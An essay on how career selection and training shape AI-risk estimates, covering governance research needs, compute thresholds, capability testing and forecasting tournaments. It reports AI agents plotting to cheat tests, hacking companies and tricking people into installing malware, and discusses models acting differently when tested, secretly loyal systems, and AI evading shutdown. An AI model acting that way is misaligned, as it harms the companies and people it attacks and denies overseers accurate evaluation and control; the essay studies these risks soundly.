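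| Subject of the list | Projects | Need machine learning | Need governance | Need both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governing very fast technological growth | 8 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Helping people reach accurate beliefs | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Treatment of AI systems that may be conscious | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Backup plans for misaligned AI, and cooperation | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 10 | 15 | 6 |

Governance skills come up more often than machine learning, as the critics would expect. But more than a third of the 27 projects need machine learning, and six need both machine learning and governance skills. The most common label is for philosophical or conceptual work, which Finnveden put on 16 projects. The field is hard to fault for overlooking philosophers, though, because they were among its founders.

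The labels probably understate the need for technical people. The project on preventing coups has no machine learning label, yet Forethought suggests in its governance list that AI companies should control access to their models' weights and review the code used in training, so that a few employees can't secretly make a system loyal to themselves. Somebody also has to train AI systems to behave properly when the usual authorities disagree about who is in charge. Opposition parties and allied governments might audit a government's AI systems, and would need technical staff to tell whether that government was deceiving them.

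The same is true of international agreements to slow down AI. The governance list includes designing chips that can't train AI, so that countries could restrict the chips that can without harming the rest of the computer industry. It also includes ways for rivals such as the United States and China to check each other for secret AI research. Counting these two projects as technical would raise the number that need machine learning to 12.

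Some of the subjects that critics call neglected suit programmers well. Critch complained that the field ignored how AI systems with different owners would compete and bargain. Four of the six projects on Forethought's list about backup plans and cooperation need machine learning. One idea is to test whether AI systems become spiteful when they train only on games in which one player's gain is another's loss, and whether adding games that reward cooperation prevents it. Machine learning researchers already have the skills for this work, so a lack of skills doesn't explain why it was neglected.

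Building trust between a company and the public also takes both engineers and social scientists. Forethought's list about accurate beliefs proposes ways for outsiders to check that a developer has not slipped its own political bias into a model. An expert could repeat some of the developer's experiments, but people without the time or knowledge would have to rely on someone they trust. An engineer could design the experiments, but would probably need a social scientist's help to find out whom the public would believe.

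Research on how to treat AI systems that may be conscious is mostly split into separate technical and legal projects. Forethought's list of projects on digital minds includes machine learning experiments to test whether AI systems have preferences. It also includes the question of how a democracy could give political rights to beings that anyone can copy by the million, and suggests that people without legal training hire a lawyer.

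All of this comes from one person's list, and the projects vary greatly in size. Finnveden may have thought first of work that would suit the people he knew, many of whom are technical. None of his eight labels is for law, diplomacy or security, although several of the projects require expertise in those fields. A former ambassador making a similar list would probably include less work for programmers.

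### Counting chips and testing models

Policy researchers may also focus on the problems that are easiest to study. Two of the field's favourite policy tools, computing thresholds and model tests, turn a political question into something an engineer can measure.

A computing threshold is a legal rule that applies to AI systems whose training took more than a certain number of calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six:

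calculations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. Twice as much data would bring the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above it. But if a better method later produced an equally capable model with half the calculations, the rule would not cover that model. The number of calculations is easy to work out, but the important things are what the model can do and who controls it.

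Arms control has run into the same difficulty. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite, but not their warheads, which satellites couldn't see. Both countries then deployed missiles with several warheads each. The negotiators had limited what was easy to count, but they had a sound reason, because neither country would have trusted a limit it couldn't check.

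The case for computing thresholds is similar. A developer can estimate how much computation a training run will need before it starts, while there is still time to take precautions. A high threshold affects only the few companies that can afford such training. The necessary data centres are also hard to hide. A government that tracks large amounts of computing power can see who is accumulating it, which would help prevent power concentration as well as misaligned takeover.

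Testing models addresses what people fear more directly than counting calculations does. A tester checks, for example, whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when a model fails such a test, its developer and the other leading companies should stop related work until they have suitable safeguards. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that companies building human-level AI should test their models for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that those companies should pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous ones.

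Experts reached this agreement very early. Apart from companies' own accounts of their tests, *Coordinated Pausing* found only one introductory paper on testing for dangerous capabilities and one proposal for building regulation around it. The experts can't have been relying on a long record of successful tests. They may have liked the idea because it seemed feasible, but there is also a good argument for it even without such a record. Companies and governments that disagree about the probability of a catastrophe may still be able to agree on what they would do if a test gave a particular result.

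Tests can miss dangers, though. A tester who fails to get dangerous behaviour out of a model may not have tried hard enough, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. Testers can measure how well a model answers questions about viruses, but not whether a president intends to use it against the courts. They might find a secret loyalty that somebody had trained into a system, but there would be no secret to find in a system that openly obeys the head of government.

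Technical governance, the work Alice took up when she left alignment, consists largely of tools like these. If most people who move into policy are engineers, they may improve the measurements and leave the bargaining, drafting and persuasion to others. Policy work could then grow a lot while the field remained short of the skills that Critch and Dickens find missing. Headcounts and grant totals would not show the shortage, because chip design and treaty negotiation can both be classed as policy.

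### When an AI agent breaks in

Events in 2026 made security harder to separate from alignment, although it looks like a separate profession with its own training. In September, New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) referred to recent reports of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) plotting to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. It called this behaviour alarming and "a warning shot". The legislators were arguing for regulation, so they had a reason to stress the danger.

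An alignment researcher would see these events as AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. A security engineer at one of the hacked companies would see them as break-ins, and it would make little difference at first whether the intruder was a person or a program. Both descriptions are correct. The developer could have trained the agent differently, confined it more securely or watched it more closely, and the hacked companies could have had stronger defences.

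Cases like these would be hard to classify in a survey that divides the risk among causes. If an agent disabled a power grid without being told to attack anything, nobody would have misused it, but poor security might have contributed as much as poor alignment.

The reports also gave people outside alignment a reason to take unintended goals seriously. Before 2026, a security engineer could reasonably have thought that an AI agent breaking into companies by itself was a mostly theoretical worry. Someone who raised their estimate of misaligned takeover after reading the reports would be responding to evidence, whether their career had been in alignment or computer security.

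## How much should a reader correct an estimate for who gave it?

A reader can usually find out the job of the person who gave an estimate of AI risk, but not which evidence or arguments persuaded that person. Knowing the job helps a little in judging the estimate, but how far to correct it depends on how people came to join the field.

### A lopsided field

Imagine 1,000 people with technical skills and 1,000 with policy skills. In each group, half think misaligned takeover is the greatest danger from AI and half think power concentration is. Technical skills suit work on takeover, and policy skills suit work on power concentration. Of the people whose skills suit the danger they fear most, 20% want to join the field, compared with 5% of the others. The field takes every technical person who wants to join but has places for only a fifth of the policy people who do.

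| Skills | Greatest fear | Want to join | Get a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Misaligned takeover | 100 | 100 |
| Technical | Power concentration | 25 | 25 |
| Policy | Misaligned takeover | 25 | 5 |
| Policy | Power concentration | 100 | 20 |
| Total | | 250 | 150 |

Of the 150 people who got in, 105 (70%) put takeover first, compared with 50% outside. But nobody changed their mind, and no employer asked about anyone's opinions. The shortage of policy places caused the whole difference, since half of the 250 who wanted to join put takeover first.

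A reader who knew the members' professions could correct for this. Of the technical members, 80% (100 out of 125) rank takeover first, compared with 20% of the policy members (5 out of 25). Weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 50%, which matches the outside population. Pollsters make a similar adjustment when too many of their respondents are old or well educated.

The correction only works here because two errors cancel out. The share of policy members who put takeover first is 20%, which is 30 points lower than among the people they came from, while the other group's share, 80%, is 30 points too high. Suppose only 10% of the policy people who fear power concentration wanted to join. The field would then take 10 of them instead of 20, a third of its policy members would put takeover first, and the equal-weight average would be 57% instead of 50%.

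### When both groups agree

Now suppose the organisations that hire policy people exist mainly to prevent misaligned takeover, so they attract people who already fear it. Among policy people, 20% of those who put takeover first want to join, compared with 5% of the others. With the same shortage of places, 20 people who put takeover first and 5 others get in. Takeover now comes first for 80% of the policy members, the same as for the technical members, so any weighting of policy and technical members gives 80%, even though the outside population is still evenly split.

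In a survey of this field, technical and policy researchers would agree perfectly. Someone might conclude that the field had no selection effect, even though its views are further from the outside population's than before. The small gap between the professions in the 2020 survey is therefore a poor guide to how much selection has occurred in AI safety.

Philosophy has a well-known case of beliefs influencing who enters a field. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, whereas most philosophers don't. An obvious explanation is that believers are more likely to want to spend a career on the subject. Comparing specialists trained in logic with those trained in history wouldn't reveal this influence, because belief could have drawn both groups to the field.

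AI safety programmes such as MATS openly select applicants for their beliefs about AI risk. If the most worried people tend to be the ones who fear takeover, this will skew how recruits divide the risk between takeover and other dangers.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Odds of 4 to 1 mean that four people put takeover first for every one who doesn't, which is 80%. If people who put takeover first are k times as likely to join as people who don't, then

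odds inside the field = k × odds outside.

In the example k is 4, so odds of 1 to 1 outside become 4 to 1 inside. A reader who sees 80% inside the field and has a guess about k can work backwards:

| k | Share outside who put takeover first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 8 | 33% |

The right value of k for AI safety is unknown. Measuring it would require asking people outside the field what they think, and a reader who had their answers would no longer need the formula.

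### People who joined because they were persuaded

This correction assumes that people had made up their minds before they knew much about the subject. Many AI safety researchers would say they studied the arguments first, found them sound and joined the field for that reason. Geologists are much more likely than other people to think the Earth is billions of years old, but hardly anyone discounts their view on the grounds that people who believe in a young Earth seldom study geology.

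Suppose 150 people, evenly split on which of the two dangers to put first, spend a year studying AI risk. At the end, 120 of them put takeover first, and all 150 join the field. As before, 80% of the field and 50% of the outside population put takeover first. But a reader who corrected the 80% to 50% would be replacing the conclusions of everyone who had studied the question with the first impressions of people who hadn't.

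Studying the question doesn't rule out selection, though, because people can also leave. Suppose instead that 200 people study the question and the arguments for putting takeover first persuade only 100 of them. Then 80 of the persuaded and 20 of the unpersuaded take jobs in the field. The field is again at 80%, and every member is well informed, but the arguments persuaded only half of the people who studied them. Surveys of the field wouldn't include the 80 unpersuaded people who did something else.

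A reader who cannot tell whether researchers began to fear AI before or after they studied it, and thinks the two equally likely, could reasonably settle on 65%, halfway between 50% and 80%. To improve on that estimate, the reader needs to know what researchers thought before they joined the field, or what outsiders conclude when they study the same arguments.

### An evening at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, recorded people's views before and after they heard the case for worrying. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same survey questions before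 and after.

The audience estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Their average was 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2%. The audience's average was therefore about 34 points higher than the researchers' before the event, and it rose by about 6 points after an hour of argument. Some of the 34-point gap may be because the researchers' question didn't specify that companies were largely unimpeded, or because AI has progressed since 2023. Even so, the audience's views probably had more to do with who chose to attend than with anything Soares said.

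People who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most:

| Had heard about the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The newcomers' response is what one would expect if the arguments are persuasive. But if studying the arguments makes people worried, those who had read most should have been the most worried before the talk, and Kestin and Soares found no significant sign of that. The comparison is hard to interpret, because newcomers who chose to attend a talk about a book with that title were probably worried already.

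Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, who was one of the two people who ran the survey. The "experts" rated their own expertise, and only two of the ten changed their answers. There was no later round of questions, so we can't tell whether the newcomers' 12-point change lasted.

### Paying outsiders to study the question

A stronger test would be to pay people who had never chosen to work on AI risk to study it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried something close to this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events over short periods, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. They worked in teams and could win prize money for accuracy.

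The organisers hoped discussion would bring the two groups' views closer, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023) reported large disagreements and very little convergence. The figures for all causes below come from *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the AI rows, "experts" means only the AI specialists.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
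| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Experts also gave higher estimates than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and from biological threats, though the difference was much larger for AI. This could be because people who fear a danger are more likely to work on it, or because superforecasters generally underrate rare disasters.

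In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander suspected that participants failed to converge because many had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute ran a second study in April and May 2023, partly to check objections like this.

For that study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected each of them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, suggested or approved the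 domain experts in this group.

Participants received hourly pay for eight weeks. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. Sceptics read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this might be the most important century and could question specialists in AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side in which they summarised each other's views. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments well.

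After the debates, the two groups still disagreed almost as much as before. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI that spring, not to the debates.

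These results count against the idea that anyone who studies the arguments carefully will end up very worried. But the sceptics had already spent months on the tournament and still put the risk below 1%, so their group excluded anyone the arguments had already persuaded. The concerned participants were selected for the opposite view. A fairer test would choose people at random from several professions, ask for their risk allocations, pay them to study for 80 hours and ask again.

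Track records don't settle which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 tournament questions whose answers were known. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The experts did better on AI progress, although it surprised them too. Across four tests of AI ability, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave them 9.7%. One of those outcomes was AI systems' gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

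The experts also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, but there the experts were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps people who go into a field tend to expect a lot of progress in it, which happened to be right for AI and wrong for hydrogen. Among all participants, accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relationship with estimates of the long-term risks, so a reader can't use that accuracy to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

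### Where the two camps put the danger

The 2023 study also asked what would cause the harm, so it offers a rare look at how people outside the field divide the risk. These are the medians for 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system intentionally causes human extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| An AI system causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
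| People's misuse of AI makes life much worse | 2% | 4% |

The sceptics' estimate for intentional extinction by an AI system was one six-hundredth of the concerned group's. Their estimate for extinction through misuse was about one seventeenth of the concerned group's, but they thought it twice as likely as the concerned group did that misuse would make life much worse. Misuse makes up about 3% of the concerned group's total extinction risk and half of the sceptics'. These shares are rough because they come from adding the medians in the three extinction rows, and medians don't add exactly.

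A reader who moved from the concerned group's figures towards the sceptics' would lower the total risk and give misuse a larger share of it. Critics of the field ask for much the same correction. The sceptics' share for misuse is uncertain, though, because few people can reliably tell a chance of 0.01% from one of 0.03%. The study also recruited the concerned group because they expected AI to cause a catastrophe, so their high figures for the most direct ways an AI system could cause one are unsurprising. There was no separate row for power concentration. A dictatorship that used AI to make people miserable might count in the last row, but a stable one whose subjects were fairly content would not.

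The disagreement was also largely about timing. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the concerned group gave a 35% chance before 2100 and the sceptics gave 7.6%. Over the next thousand years, the figures were 40% and 30%. A reader correcting an estimate for its author's outlook would need to change it much more for this century than for the next thousand years.

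### Two ways to split the difference

A reader could compromise by giving both camps equal weight, but the result depends on how they average the estimates. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Forecasters often average the odds instead, by multiplying them together and taking the square root. The concerned group's odds are 1 to 4 and the sceptics' are about 1 to 832. The square root of 4 × 832 is about 58, so the combined odds are about 1 to 58, or 1.7%.

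Both answers give the camps equal weight, yet one is six times the other. The ordinary average suits a reader who thinks one camp is right but has no idea which. Averaging the odds makes more sense if both camps are making honest errors above and below the same true value. Since the camps seem to reason in different ways, the ordinary average is easier to defend here, but neither method determines how much weight the sceptics deserve.

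For some purposes, the size of the correction hardly matters. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both risks were far too high. Deciding whether to act on AI risk therefore requires less precision than deciding how to divide money between preventing takeovers and preventing coups.

### Checking the reasons

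The concerned and sceptical groups in the 2023 study differed over whose opinions they found informative. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what participants would think if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of the risk. The five included Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and Soares. The concerned group would have found this one of the most informative events on the list, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not have changed their estimates. The sceptics would have learned most from superforecasters becoming more worried, which mattered less to the concerned group.

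The sceptics in effect applied a complete correction to alignment researchers by treating a change in their views as no evidence, which seems too much. Someone who joined a field because of a belief can still learn something that changes it. An alignment researcher who becomes less worried is going against both her earlier view and her professional interest, so her change of mind should count for more than if she had repeated her earlier view for another year.

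The camps also trusted different kinds of argument. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and wanted real demonstrations. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that professional training may be one cause of this difference, along with knowledge of AI, personality and social incentives. A mathematician, for example, is used to trusting a long argument if every step looks valid. If training biases views of AI risk, it may do so partly by shaping which arguments people trust, which can happen without anyone favouring the dangers they know how to work on.

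Some disagreements come from how people set out the problem. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics list what must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned people list what must go right for it to survive. Suppose someone knows too little to do better than give each item on either list a 50% chance, assuming the earlier items have happened. If four things must go wrong, the chance of extinction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If three things must go right, the chance of survival is 12.5%, so the chance of extinction is 87.5%. A reader can check for this effect without knowing anything about the author by writing out the other list and comparing the two answers.

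New evidence can also bring estimates closer together. Of the possible events before 2030 that the study considered, the one most likely to bring the camps together was a finding on whether AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. For a typical pair 22.7 points apart, the finding would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, mostly because the concerned participant would worry less if no such ability appeared. But the sceptics generally said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them more than theory had. The 2026 reports of AI agents breaking into companies are at least closer to that kind of evidence, and asking the same 22 people the same questions again would show whether the sceptics have become more worried.

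Breaking an estimate into parts also lets a reader correct only the parts that the author is badly placed to judge. Suppose an alignment researcher puts misaligned takeover at 10%. She thinks there is a 40% chance that powerful AI systems will acquire dangerous goals, a 50% chance that such systems would then escape their developers' control, and a 50% chance that governments would fail to stop them after that. The reader might accept the first two figures, which concern her own subject, and ask a specialist in emergency government about the third. If the specialist says 20%, the estimate falls to 4%, and if he says 80%, it rises to 16%. The reader can do the same with a lawyer's estimate of the chance of a coup. The lawyer may know how courts and armies would respond, but an engineer is better placed to say whether a secretly loyal AI system would get past its testers.
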